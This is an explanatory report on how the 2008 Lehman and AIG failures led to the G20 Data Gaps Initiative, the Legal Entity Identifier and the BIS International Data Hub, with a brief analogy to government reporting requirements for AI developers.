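# The G20 Data Gaps Initiative and the Legal Entity Identifier, and what they show about international reporting on AI

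## What regulators could not see in 2008

The G20 Data Gaps Initiative is an international programme to fill gaps in official economic and financial statistics. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one company, fund or public body worldwide. Both grew out of the financial crisis that began in August 2007 and intensified in September 2008, when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the US government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). Central banks and supervisors, the public authorities that license financial firms and check their finances, had to decide which firms to save without knowing who would lose money if they let one fail.

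Regulators lacked information about Lehman and AIG for different reasons. The banks that dealt with Lehman had records of their contracts but could not add them up, because no common code linked Lehman's many companies. At AIG, one subsidiary had sold vast amounts of protection against losses on mortgage securities, and no authority collected records of the contracts.

### One bank, thousands of companies

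A legal entity is a company, fund, trust or public body that can sign contracts in its own name and has its own assets and debts. A large business is usually a corporate group, made up of a parent company and the many legal entities it owns or controls, called subsidiaries. A counterparty is the party on the other side of a financial contract. Anyone who traded with "Lehman Brothers" had one particular Lehman company as their counterparty.

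Published counts of Lehman Brothers' companies differ widely. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors from many countries, gives a figure of 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries in its *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). Fleming and Sarkar (2014), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, give 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*. An article in the financial press, IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big*, gives more than 7,000 entities in 40 countries. Different definitions probably account for much of the spread. For example, Lehman's internal list of about 280 "legal entities" in Europe and the Middle East includes the Paris and Frankfurt offices of its London company and an "Italian Branch" of its German bank, although a branch,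 unlike a subsidiary, is legally part of the company that runs it.

Insolvency law works company by company, so what creditors recover depends partly on which company in a group owes them money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision noted that no international insolvency framework existed for financial firms. Lehman's US brokerage received emergency cash from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept it running long enough for Barclays to buy parts of it. The London company had relied on the parent for cash and lost that funding when the parent filed for bankruptcy. According to Fleming and Sarkar, creditors of three Lehman derivatives companies recovered their claims in full, while the first estimate of recovery for Lehman's creditors as a whole was about 21 percent.

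Some invented figures show what this does to the arithmetic. Suppose a bank's contracts with Lehman's London company are worth $50 million in the bank's favour, and its contracts with a Lehman company in New York are worth $30 million in Lehman's favour. If Lehman were a single debtor, the bank could set one sum against the other and would have $20 million at risk. Since these are two debtors, the bank generally has a $50 million claim on one insolvent company and still owes $30 million to the other. Its exposure to the group, meaning the amount it could lose, is therefore a sum over companies:

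$$E_G = \sum_{k \in G} \max(0,\; V_k - C_k)$$

Here $G$ is the set of companies in the group, $V_k$ is the net value to the bank of all its contracts with company $k$ (where those contracts allow netting), and $C_k$ is the collateral the bank holds from that company. Banks had staff and software for valuing contracts, but many lacked a reliable way to tell which records referred to the same company $k$ and which companies belonged in $G$.

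### Why the banks could not do the sum

Joseph Tracy, an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008, later described the weekend of Lehman's collapse to Rumsey in *Envisioning Comprehensive Entity Identification for the U.S. Federal Government*. Supervisors asked the major financial institutions for their total exposure to Lehman. The banks consistently replied that they did not know, and that "it will probably take weeks if not months to get an answer". According to Tracy, the banks' risk systems contained the exposures, but nobody had designed those systems to add them up across several thousand Lehman entities.

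Tracy went on to chair the committee that oversees the LEI, and the foundation that runs the LEI co-published Rumsey's paper, so neither source is neutral. But the recollection fits evidence from closer to the time. *Towards a common financial language*, by Ali, Haldane and Nahai-Williamson of the Bank of England (2012), cited a 2010 review by a group of national supervisors, which found that the best-run firms took several hours or days to add up exposures across their own balance sheets, and that some firms could take weeks.

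Departments within each bank had built their own codes for customers and counterparties (Bottega and Powell, 2011, *Creating a Linchpin for Financial Data*), so the same company could have one code on the lending desk and another on the derivatives desk. Stock exchanges and authorities also assigned their own codes. In the United States alone, one firm could have a number from the banking supervisors, another from a securities regulator and a third as an investment adviser (Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed, 2017, *Collective Action*). Commercial data vendors sold further codes under contracts that restricted how customers could reuse them.

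When two databases share no identifying code, an analyst has to match companies by name, and Lehman's names were hard to match. Its London company is "Lehman Brothers International Europe" in the internal list, and "LBIE" where the same list gives its branches. Fleming and Sarkar write "Lehman Brothers International (Europe)" in their text and "Lehman Brothers International Europe Ltd." in their organisation chart. A program that compares names letter by letter would treat these as four companies. A looser matching rule could merge separate companies, such as "Lehman Brothers Europe Limited" and "Lehman Brothers Limited", which have their own entries in the list. No name-matching rule would link "Calimmaco" or "SPF 5", which are also in the list, to Lehman, because neither name contains the word "Lehman".

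A bank that wanted to know its total exposure had to pull contracts from each department's system, match the names largely by hand, find out who owned each company, net the contracts company by company, and then add up the results. Asking the traders whom they had dealt with was unreliable. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision noted that Lehman could make a trade in one company and book it in another, and that its business lines did not necessarily match its separate companies.

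Lehman also had a large volume of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a borrower's ability to repay. *Lehman Brothers' ADR Procedures for Resolving Its Derivative Contracts in Bankruptcy* (Olejnik, 2012) gives a figure of about 1.2 million transactions with some 6,500 counterparties; Fleming and Sarkar give more than 900,000 contracts. Ali and colleagues compared Lehman with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 with $150 billion of exposures in privately negotiated derivatives, spread over a handful of Wall Street firms. Lehman had $800 billion of such exposures, with thousands of counterparties.

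A bank needed to know only its own exposure to Lehman, but a central bank that wanted to know which firms Lehman's failure might bring down needed to know every bank's exposure to Lehman and the banks' exposures to one another. Ali and colleagues wrote that no data existed in 2008 to monitor this network of exposures in any meaningful way.

Specialists already knew about these problems. Couillault and colleagues trace them to the failure of Continental Illinois, a large American bank, in 1984. In 2001 the International Organization for Standardization received a request to explore a common business identifier, but no action followed for several years. Couillault and colleagues give an economic explanation. A shared code is worth little until most firms use it, so the first firms to switch would have paid for a benefit that went mainly to others. The vendors also had good reason to keep their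 own codes proprietary.

How much harm the missing code did is uncertain. Rumsey attributes dire consequences to it and cites a US Treasury estimate of $19.2 trillion in lost household wealth, but that figure covers the whole crisis and does not isolate the share due to bad identification. Lehman's managers also had trouble with their own figures. Ali and colleagues report that a mistaken omission of $6 billion in commercial property seriously distorted what the board saw in the months before the failure. Fleming and Sarkar emphasize the lack of any plan for bankruptcy, and cite one account that the abrupt filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. A universal code would have given the authorities a faster answer that weekend, but it would not have made Lehman solvent.

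### AIG and the contracts that no authority collected

AIG was once the world's largest insurance company. *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the official watchdog over the US rescue fund, traces the company's trouble largely to a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, and to derivatives called credit default swaps that were tied to mortgage-backed securities. A credit default swap works much like insurance, in that the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular bond or loan defaults. The contract may also require the seller to hand over collateral when the bond loses value or when the seller's own credit rating falls, so a seller can run out of cash long before most of the bonds have defaulted.

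A common company code would have helped little in AIG's case. AIG's counterparties knew whom they had bought protection from, but they could not see how much AIG had sold to everyone else. The protection's worth depended on that total, since AIG would have to pay all the buyers at about the same time. The total came to light at public expense. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010), a polemical report that accuses the Federal Reserve of a cover-up, puts the payments to AIG's swap counterparties at $62.1 billion.

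The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded in 2011 that millions of derivatives contracts between important institutions, "unseen and unknown in this unregulated market", had added to the panic (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2011). According to the same article, only the commission's six Democratic members supported its conclusions, and the Republicans cited other causes.

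AIG had several supervisors, each of which saw only part of the group's exposure to American housing. Insurance Journal (2011), in its account of the inquiry, reported that US law barred state insurance regulators from regulating AIG's credit default swaps, although the swaps resembled insurance. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the holding company, and defended itself by arguing that it could do little about AIG Financial Products because the credit derivatives market was unregulated, according to Risk.net, in *US regulation*. The state regulators were working with AIG on a different mortgage risk. AIG lent out its securities, took cash in return and invested the cash in mortgage-related assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites testimony by Eric Dinallo, a former New York insurance superintendent, that the state regulators had been pressing AIG to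 shrink those investments.

Missing data was only part of the failure. AIG did not have to hold capital in reserve against the protection it sold. A supervisor with a complete list of the swaps and no power to demand reserves would have understood the danger but could have done little about it.

### Confidential reports and published statistics

In 2008, governments already collected a great deal of financial data in two forms, supervisory data and official statistics. Supervisory data cover a single firm, which reports them to its supervisor. The supervisor keeps them confidential because they contain business secrets and because news of a weakness can start a run. Official statistics cover a country or a sector. A central bank or statistical office compiles them and publishes them as totals meant to conceal individual firms' data.

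If a German bank had large claims on Lehman's London company, its German supervisor might find them in the bank's reports, but an American supervisor would not see them without an agreement to share data. The published statistics would include the claims only in a total for German banks' claims on the United Kingdom, without identifying Lehman or its American parent. Neither the bank's reports nor the published statistics could show which banks worldwide stood to lose from Lehman's failure.

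In April 2009 a working group of the G20 asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to survey such gaps. The G20 is a forum in which the governments of 19 large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union coordinate economic policy. The IMF monitors the economies of its roughly 190 member countries and lends to governments in difficulty. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to coordinate financial rules. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which appears later in this history, serves as a bank for central banks, compiles statistics on international banking and hosts committees such as the Basel Committee.

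The IMF and FSB replied that October in *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009). The report did not blame the crisis on poor statistics, but it argued that the crisis had exposed gaps and that some of these affected its course, because markets and policymakers were caught unprepared in areas that existing sources covered badly: complex instruments, entities that banks kept off their balance sheets, and links between institutions across borders. Some useful figures, including data on cross-border bank exposures, came out too late. Averages were also a weakness, since a healthy average can hide a few very fragile firms. The report's 20 recommendations became the Data Gaps Initiative. It warned that some of them would run into confidentiality rules and that some countries might need new legal powers to collect the data.

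As that warning suggests, all four bodies can agree on a standard, but they cannot make a bank or a company follow it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) states in its own reports, including the *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), that its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. The IMF's founding treaty does oblige member countries to supply certain economic data, but the recommendations of 2009 were not binding. Firms must follow a standard only once a parliament or a national regulator writes it into law. Until then, the standard is what Couillault and colleagues call "soft law", which works through agreement and moral pressure.

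### The same questions about AI

Governments have begun to require reports from companies that build artificial intelligence, and readers need four terms to understand these requirements. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data, with few hand-written rules. An agent is a system, built on a model, that takes actions to complete a task, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. Legislators define this group by training compute and sometimes also by revenue.

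A developer can train a model in one country, sell access to it through a subsidiary in a second, and have customers in dozens more who build it into their own branded products. If one of those products causes serious harm, the local authority has to find out which model it uses, which legal entity is responsible for that model, and whether authorities elsewhere have received reports about it. Banks with Lehman contracts had similar trouble identifying legal entities in 2008. Authorities may also face the problem regulators had with AIG, if the important facts are ones that no government requires companies to report, or that several governments hold separately and may not share.

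## The G20 Data Gaps Initiative

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the 20 recommendations behind the Data Gaps Initiative (DGI) in St Andrews, Scotland, in November 2009, according to a note the IMF and FSB wrote for a conference the following April. In this programme, a data gap is a statistic that policymakers need but that a country does not publish, publishes too late, or compiles in a way that prevents comparison with other countries.

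Twenty-five economies now take part: the G20's 19 countries, the European Union, and five FSB members outside the G20 (Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland). No treaty or law requires them to.

### Three phases since 2009

The IMF and FSB sorted the original recommendations under four headings: risk inside the financial sector, financial links across borders, the vulnerability of national economies to shocks, and the communication of official statistics. Some recommendations extended existing data. The IMF had just begun to publish Financial Soundness Indicators, ratios that describe the health of a country's banks, but only 14 of the 45 economies in the first release belonged to the G20. Others called for new data, such as a common template for the exposures of the largest banks, which later led to the International Data Hub.

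One recommendation revived a plan from October 1998, the year Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. A group of governments called the G22 had proposed a working party on how to publish the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds and other large investors, but nobody carried the proposal out. In 2009 the IMF and FSB wrote that closing such gaps typically takes several years and requires strong institutions and sustained political support. Their first recommendation committed their own staff to report to the G20's ministers every year. They have done so, and the IMF's list of DGI documents has at least one report for every year from 2010 to 2025.

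The first phase ran until September 2015 and dealt mainly with definitions and reporting frameworks. The second ran until December 2021 and aimed at regular publication. It had 20 new or revised recommendations, each with specific targets. The third has 14 recommendations: seven on climate change, two on the distribution of income and wealth among households, three on fintech (financial services delivered through new digital technology), and two on statisticians' access to data held by companies and other government departments. G20 leaders welcomed this plan at their Bali summit in November 2022. Work started in earnest in 2023, and the phase should end in 2027.

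### How the programme works without legal force

An Inter-Agency Group coordinates the work. Its members include the BIS, the European Central Bank, the EU's statistical office Eurostat, the IMF, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations and the World Bank. For the third phase, these agencies set up nine task teams, each chaired by someone from one of the agencies or the FSB. Experts from the participating economies work out the details in these teams.

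According to the IMF's October 2025 progress report, *G20 Data Gaps Initiative*, national statisticians need an agreed method, source data with tools to process them, and an agreed reporting template before they can produce a comparable series.

If every statistical office chose its own way to reconcile household surveys with national accounts, two countries could publish different levels of income inequality merely because their methods differed. Suppose a country's national accounts put total household income at $100 billion, but the answers to a household survey add up to only $80 billion. The simplest correction multiplies every household's reported income by 1.25. This leaves each household's share unchanged, so it understates inequality if most of the missing income belongs to rich households that avoid surveys or underreport. The OECD has built a tool that combines proportional scaling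 with a correction to top incomes based on a Pareto distribution, a formula under which a few households receive a large share of income.

The task team on digital money wrote three templates that set out what each economy reports. One covers digital currencies that central banks issue, one covers the issuers of stablecoins (privately issued tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar), and one covers the firms that hold crypto assets for customers. The templates are for quarterly figures, and the team divided the items into "core" and "advanced" so that compilers know what to collect first.

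The workplan then gives a full target and a lower, second-best target. South Africa, for example, plans to meet the second-best target by publishing its household distribution data every three years (IMF, *2025 DGI-3 Global Conference Key Takeaways*, 2025).

Every year the Inter-Agency Group surveys the participating economies, and each economy picks one of four answers for each gap:

- The gap is closed, which means that the data are public on an official government website.
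- The economy is addressing the gap, which means that it has a programme of work, or a plan for one, and has set aside resources.
- The gap is not material, which means that policymakers in that economy can do without the data.
- The gap is not an immediate priority, which means that the economy needs the data for good policy but cannot spare the resources.

The answers go into a public dashboard, a coloured grid with a column for each economy and a row for each recommendation. The IMF sends it to the G20's finance ministers, who can quickly see where their own countries lag behind. In their closing report on the second phase (2022), the IMF and FSB attributed part of the programme's success to this "peer pressure mechanism" and to the G20's explicit support. They added that backing from central banks and finance ministries had helped statistical programmes get the resources to expand. But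 they were assessing their own programme, and nobody can observe what the same governments would have published without it.

### One gap, from recommendation to published series

Cross-border bank lending is a good example because the BIS had collected international banking statistics from central banks since long before the crisis, and the weaknesses in the data were specific. In 2009 the IMF and FSB asked all G20 economies to take part in this collection (recommendation 10). They also asked the BIS to separate out lending to non-bank financial firms and to show how banks fund themselves (recommendation 11).

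The BIS publishes two sets of these statistics, which assign the same loan to different countries. Suppose the London branch of a Japanese bank lends $100 million to a company in the United States. The branch raises $60 million from an American investment fund and gets the other $40 million from the bank's head office in Tokyo.

| View | Whose banks | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | Banks located in the United Kingdom | $100 million on the United States |
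| Residence | Banks located in Japan | $40 million on the United Kingdom |
| Nationality, consolidated | Japanese banks worldwide | $100 million on the United States |

The residence view, which the BIS calls locational, classifies each office by the country it is in. It fits the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world, and it counts the $40 million that moved inside the bank. The consolidated view groups offices by the nationality of their parent bank and cancels out positions between them. If the American company defaults, a Japanese bank bears the loss and Japanese authorities may have to deal with the consequences. The residence figures alone would show a British exposure to the United States and a Japanese exposure to Britain.

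A guarantee can change the claim's country again. If a German parent company had guaranteed the American company's debt, the BIS's "ultimate risk" figures would assign the $100 million to Germany, because they classify claims by the residence of whoever finally has to pay.

Recommendation 11 concerned a gap in the data on banks' liabilities. The locational statistics covered both claims and liabilities, but the consolidated statistics covered only claims, according to conference slides that the IMF published. The consolidated figures would have shown the Japanese bank's $100 million loan but not the $60 million it owed to an American fund. If that fund demanded its money back, the bank would need to find dollars elsewhere at short notice. BIS economists had reconstructed such funding patterns in a March 2009 article on the shortage of US dollars in global banking, and the IMF (2010) recorded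 that proposals for better data followed from that research.

The Committee on the Global Financial System (CGFS), a group of central bankers that oversees the BIS's banking statistics, consulted on the proposals in September 2009 and set up a working group under the Swiss National Bank in March 2010. It approved the changes in January 2012, according to its paper *Improving the BIS international banking statistics* (2012).

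The changes came in two stages, according to another set of IMF slides. The first stage extended the locational statistics to banks' full financial balance sheets, including business within their host country, and let analysts combine the bank's nationality, the location of its office and the location of its counterparty for each position. In the example, an analyst could now see that Japanese banks' offices in the United Kingdom had $100 million of claims on the United States. These data began in 2012 and reached central banks in 2013. The second stage added detail on types of borrower, including non-bank financial firms, and on the currencies, instruments and maturities of banks' funding. Its data began in 2013 and reached central banks in 2015.

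So central banks received the complete set about six years after the recommendation, even though the BIS already had a working collection and a committee with authority over it. Adding new countries took even longer. A 2011 presentation in the IMF's archive warned that this would take years, because "it is a lot of work for a country to start reporting".

At the end of 2021, every G20 country except Argentina reported the locational statistics, but only 13 G20 economies included the 2012 improvements. Thirteen reported the consolidated statistics, ten of them with every improvement, according to the IMF and FSB. The BIS (2017) had already acknowledged that the improvements left some gaps and had set up a study group to look for others. Even with every improvement, the statistics are totals that do not identify individual banks or borrowers.

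### Results of the second phase

The IMF and FSB's closing report gives counts for the G20's 20 economies, including the European Union. A selection of these counts shows how uneven the results were at the end of 2021.

| Statistic | G20 economies that reported it |
|---|---|
| At least one index of house prices | 20 |
| Foreign assets and liabilities, quarterly | 20 |
| Inward direct investment | 19 |
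| Cross-border bank positions, locational | 18 |
| Foreign securities, by sector of the holder | 16 |
| Cross-border bank claims, consolidated | 13 |
| Debt of general government | 12 |
| Quarterly non-financial accounts by sector (all or part of the target) | 10 |
| Prices of commercial property | 10 |
| Currency composition of foreign assets and liabilities | 8 |

Economies did best where they could extend an established survey. All of them took part in the BIS's 2019 survey of currency and derivatives markets, and all relevant countries had begun the most detailed stage of reporting on the largest banks. By the end of 2021 there was no harmonised method for measuring commercial property prices, so the ten economies that reported them may not have measured the same thing.

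The IMF and FSB listed 11 of the 20 recommendations as not fully implemented in some economies. Work on three of them, household distribution and two on data exchange and sharing, continued in the third phase. The other eight went to the agencies that led them:

- loans against securities (repos and similar deals)
- securities statistics
- accounts by sector of the economy
- foreign assets and liabilities
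- international banking statistics
- cross-border exposures of companies other than banks
- public debt
- commercial property prices

Several items on this list address problems from 2008. The 2009 report described how some companies had borrowed through offshore entities without policymakers' knowledge, and how some exporters in emerging markets had booked currency derivatives abroad, where their own authorities could not see them. Twelve years later, 13 G20 economies separately identified non-financial companies in their locational banking data.

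The IMF and FSB blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for part of the shortfall, and they had already extended the phase by six months. Their October 2021 report partly supports this, as it found that progress had continued but more slowly than before the pandemic. But the closing report also mentions problems that predate the pandemic: confidentiality rules, a lack of skilled staff, and source data without the necessary detail.

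Some governments did use the new data. The Bank of Japan had collected reports on individual securities-financing deals since December 2018. It used them to map the network of lending against Japanese government bonds and to study how that network behaved in March 2020, when the pandemic hit the market. Canada published the distribution of household income, saving and wealth every quarter, which gave its officials figures for adjusting support during the pandemic. These examples come from the participating governments themselves, and show that officials consulted the data but not that they made better decisions as a result.

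### Results of the third phase so far

The dashboard covers 12 of the 14 current recommendations for each of 25 economies, making 300 cells. By August 2025, economies had closed the data gap in 38 cells (12.7 percent) and were addressing it in 187. The gap was not an immediate priority in 70 cells and was not material in five, according to the IMF.

| Recommendation | Closed | In progress | Not a priority | Not material |
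|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greenhouse gas accounts and carbon footprints | 7 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Energy accounts | 14 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Carbon footprint of foreign direct investment | 5 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 4. Climate finance | 0 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Indicators of climate risk | 1 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| 6. Subsidies that affect the climate | 0 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 7. Spending on climate mitigation and adaptation | 0 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
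| 8. Household income, consumption and saving | 2 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| 9. Household wealth | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10. Fintech credit | 2 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| 11. Digital money | 0 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| 12. Financial inclusion through fintech | 0 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

Twenty-one of the 38 closed gaps fall under the first two recommendations. Both recommendations are based on a system of environmental accounts whose methods existed before the third phase began, so economies could start compiling data immediately.

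An agreed method has not been enough to close other data gaps. The IMF rates a recommendation's readiness as "high" when the method, the template and usable sources all exist. Climate finance, digital money and financial inclusion all have that rating, but no economy has closed the gap in any of them. This is partly a matter of timing. For climate finance, 22 economies have promised more than 20,000 new data series on green bonds and shares, with most deadlines between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. For digital money, the task team was still running its first test collection in the autumn of 2025.

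Economies reported several obstacles in the survey. The most basic was access to detailed or timely data, especially when private companies, tax offices or regulators held them. In some countries, statistical offices and central banks had not yet concluded the formal agreements they needed to share data. Others lacked staff, money or expertise, or had put other international projects first. The IMF's conference summary notes that South Africa's survey figures for consumption and financial assets differed considerably from its national accounts, and that legal barriers kept compilers from accessing other sources that might have helped.

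Argentina's entry on digital money describes a different problem. A March 2024 law requires firms that deal in virtual assets to register with the country's securities commission, which also requires them to submit reports. Those reports do not contain the items that the DGI recommendation calls for, so the gap remains.

### Objections to the programme

Governments rate their own progress, and they care about the ratings. When the IMF and FSB prepared the final ratings for the second phase, participating economies asked for an assessment "made in cooperation with the relevant economies" and for a "clear and balanced narrative" about unfinished recommendations, according to a summary the IMF published. The agencies also have a stake in good results. In its press release on the 2025 report, *The Third Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-3) Delivers Insights* (2025), the IMF led with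 the 14 economies that publish energy accounts and did not mention that 38 of 300 gaps had been closed.

The programme has some safeguards against economies overstating their progress. To report a gap as closed, an economy must have published the data on an official website, where anyone can look for them. In 2025 the chairs of the task teams also made an initial assessment of every economy, which the IMF used for those that did not answer the survey. In 2024 South Korea and the European Union were counted as having closed the gap on household income. The IMF moved them back to "being addressed" in its 2025 report because they were not yet publishing their results within the target's limit of 18 months after the period the data describe.

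These checks work less well for the other answers. An economy can report that it is addressing a gap if it has funded a plan, which gives outsiders little to inspect, and this answer fills 62 percent of the grid. In one row, even "closed" means less than its definition suggests. Five economies are listed as having closed the gap on the carbon footprint of foreign investment because they have supplied input data, but the task team still has to calculate the footprints, and the economies must then approve them.

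A second complaint about voluntary targets is that governments will skip whatever is difficult. The 70 "not a priority" cells support this complaint, since an economy that chooses that answer concedes that it needs the data. Nine of the 25 economies chose it for household income, nine for household wealth and nine for climate spending. The IMF and FSB reply that economies started from very different levels, and that feasible targets and agreed fallback solutions secured a minimum of data from most of them. This is plausible for countries such as Argentina, which says it would need new national surveys before it could compile data on the distribution of wealth. But with such targets and fallbacks, two economies can both make progress on a recommendation without producing comparable figures.

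Binding rules can come from outside the DGI. In December 2024 the European Union amended its statistics law to place a general obligation on private companies to make data available for European statistics. The IMF cites this as progress on the recommendation about access to private data, but offers no evidence that the DGI caused the change. Across the programme, 11 economies said data sharing and access had improved over the year, 10 reported no change and 4 did not answer.

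Critics can also point out that the G20 turned to climate and household inequality while eight subjects from the financial crisis remained unfinished. The IMF and FSB answer that the lead agencies still monitor those subjects every year, and the 2025 progress report has an annex on them. The new list also includes subjects that affect financial stability. Fintech credit and crypto assets are growing partly outside banking supervision, as AIG's credit default swaps did before 2008, and the FSB's first collection on fintech credit, in 2024, found about $40 billion of lending assets in the ten jurisdictions that replied. The 2009 report called data gaps "an inevitable consequence of the ongoing development of markets and institutions", so a programme that never changed its subjects would have missed new gaps. Still, the unfinished items are no longer on the main dashboard and have therefore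 lost some of the ministerial attention that the IMF and FSB consider essential.

### Closing old gaps and adding new ones

The programme has had no fixed rule for when to stop work on a recommendation or start a new one. At a conference in Cape Town in June 2025, the Inter-Agency Group proposed three conditions for moving a recommendation from "implementation" to "monitoring": a final, endorsed method, available templates, and at least one round of published data from every economy that committed to a target. The task team could then wind down while the agencies monitored the recommendation.

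The third condition leaves out economies that never made a commitment. For example, the group could wind down its active work on household wealth once the committed economies had published, even if the nine that gave the subject low priority had produced nothing. That would free experts for other work, but a subject listed as "completed" by the programme would not necessarily have data from all 25 economies.

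The group has agreed only to explore a "structured approach" to new gaps, which it planned to set out in the 2026 progress report along with the rules for closing old ones. The IMF reports that participants in Cape Town wanted a future phase to respond faster to ministers' needs but also warned of "initiative fatigue" if the list of gaps kept growing. Any new gap, including one related to AI, would have to be added through the structured approach.

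According to the IMF, the same conference named scarce resources and "reduced engagement due to shifting policy priorities" as risks to the third phase. The United States, which took over the G20 presidency from South Africa for 2026, narrowed the forum's agenda. Half of the 14 recommendations concern climate change, and these are most at risk if ministers stop asking for the results. The third phase is due to end in 2027, under the British presidency.

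## The shared database on the largest banks

The International Data Hub, which opened at the BIS in March 2013, holds confidential figures on individual banks and the firms they deal with, whereas the DGI statistics in the previous section are totals. It grew out of two of the original DGI recommendations. *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*, a 2017 paper by Tissot and Bese Goksu, two officials of the BIS and the IMF, called the hub the first large-scale initiative to share such data regularly among countries.

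### What the totals hide

Suppose three banks in three countries do business with the same Dutch insurer, Firm X. The table gives their exposures to Firm X in billions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | Firm U | Firm V | Firm W | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bank | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| French bank | 0 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Japanese bank | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| All three | 10 | 9 | 8 | 13 |

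Firm X is only the second-largest exposure at each bank, so a supervisor who sees one row has no special reason to ask about it. It is the largest exposure in the bottom row. If Firm X fails, the three banks could lose up to $13 billion at the same time, and each would have reason to stop lending to the other two until it knows how much they have lost.

National regulators typically had data on their own banks. The FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011), a consultation paper on the planned database, identified cross-border links as the major gap.

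Published statistics could not supply the bottom row. In 2011 the BIS's consolidated statistics divided borrowers in each country only into banks, the public sector and everyone else, so Firm X would have been counted in the last group and not shown separately. The figures came out about three and a half months after the end of the quarter. Banks' annual reports did not help much either, because no international standard governed what they disclosed about such exposures.

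### An earlier table

Supervisors had built a table like this one before the crisis. Michael Hsu, then at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and later acting head of a US banking supervisor, described this in a speech (Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*). In the mid-2000s, large banks bought top-rated structured securities that paid, say, 0.25 percent, and bought default protection on them for 0.15 percent. They regarded the remaining 0.10 percent as risk-free. A bank would lose money only if both the security and the seller of the protection defaulted, so the trade barely showed up in reports to senior managers.

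The main sellers of this protection were a few specialist insurers. Staff at the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York drew up a table showing how much protection each bank had bought from each insurer. Hsu called the totals "eye-opening".

In late 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of supervisors from the home countries of the big global banks, began a similar exercise across borders. Each bank reported its 20 largest exposures to other banks, its 20 largest to other financial firms and its 20 largest to non-financial companies. The exercise continued until March 2013, when the Hub took over the work and some of the staff.

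### What the banks report

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) by their size, their links with other firms, how hard it would be to replace their services, their international activity and their complexity. The Hub's list of reporting banks leaves out G-SIBs whose home countries do not take part and adds a few banks that matter mainly in their own countries. In October 2023 the list had 25 G-SIBs and five of these domestic banks, from 11 jurisdictions, according to Hsu.

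The FSB planned three collections, each harder than the one before. Only the first began close to the date it had proposed.

| Data | Start proposed in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest exposures to individual firms | End of 2012 | Began in March 2013 |
| Largest providers of funding | End of 2013 | Launched in 2014, with data due in 2015 |
| Full balance sheet by country, sector and instrument | End of 2014 | Expected after mid-2017; under way in all participating jurisdictions by October 2021 |

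For the first collection, each bank lists its 50 largest counterparties. According to Oung (2013), in *Overview of data on G-SIFIs*, a presentation by the FSB's secretariat, banks rank these counterparties by the sum of short-term lending, holdings of their securities and potential losses on derivatives. They also combine connected companies and give each group one identifier, so a contract between the bank's Singapore subsidiary and Firm X's Luxembourg subsidiary counts towards the same total as a loan from the head office to Firm X itself. Banks could not calculate this total for Lehman, and the collection has them calculate it in advance for 50 groups.

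The FSB proposed that banks report several measures of each exposure, including a net one:

$$\text{net exposure} = V - H - C + P$$

As in the formula for Lehman, $V$ is the netted value of the bank's claims and $C$ is the collateral it holds. The new terms are $H$, the credit protection the bank has bought against those claims, and $P$, the excess collateral it has handed over and might not get back. If $V$ is $5 billion, $H$ is $1 billion, $C$ is $2.5 billion and $P$ is zero, the net exposure is $1.5 billion. Supervisors also need the gross figures, because protection is worth little if its seller fails, as AIG nearly did.

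The second collection covers the firms that lend to each bank. The FSB proposed including each bank's 50 largest lenders, with the amounts broken down by instrument and time left until repayment. Supervisors can use these data to see whether several banks depend on overnight loans from the same money market fund, which could withdraw from all of them at once. FSB (2014) called the missing information on funding a "substantial data gap".

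The third collection drops the names of counterparties and records each bank's whole balance sheet in categories. A supervisor can use it to find out which banks hold a lot of Italian government debt, or whether they are all increasing their property lending in the same country. The cost rises quickly with the detail. In the FSB's most detailed option for exposures, banks would have classified their positions by 30 countries, 12 sectors, 10 instrument categories, 7 currency categories and 5 maturities:

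$$30 \times 12 \times 10 \times 7 \times 5 = 126{,}000 \text{ cells}$$

That is for one bank, one quarter and one measure. The FSB's alternative used two smaller tables, one by country, sector and instrument and the other by instrument, currency and maturity, with 3,950 cells in total. But those tables could not show how much of a bank's lending to Brazilian companies was in dollars. The banking industry group IIF (2015) wrote that the FSB had reduced the complexity over several rounds of revision but that the data requirements "remain substantial". Tracy, the New York Fed official who had described the weekend of Lehman's collapse, presented the plan in 2016 and said that collection would begin in 2017, at least a year after the FSB settled the final version.

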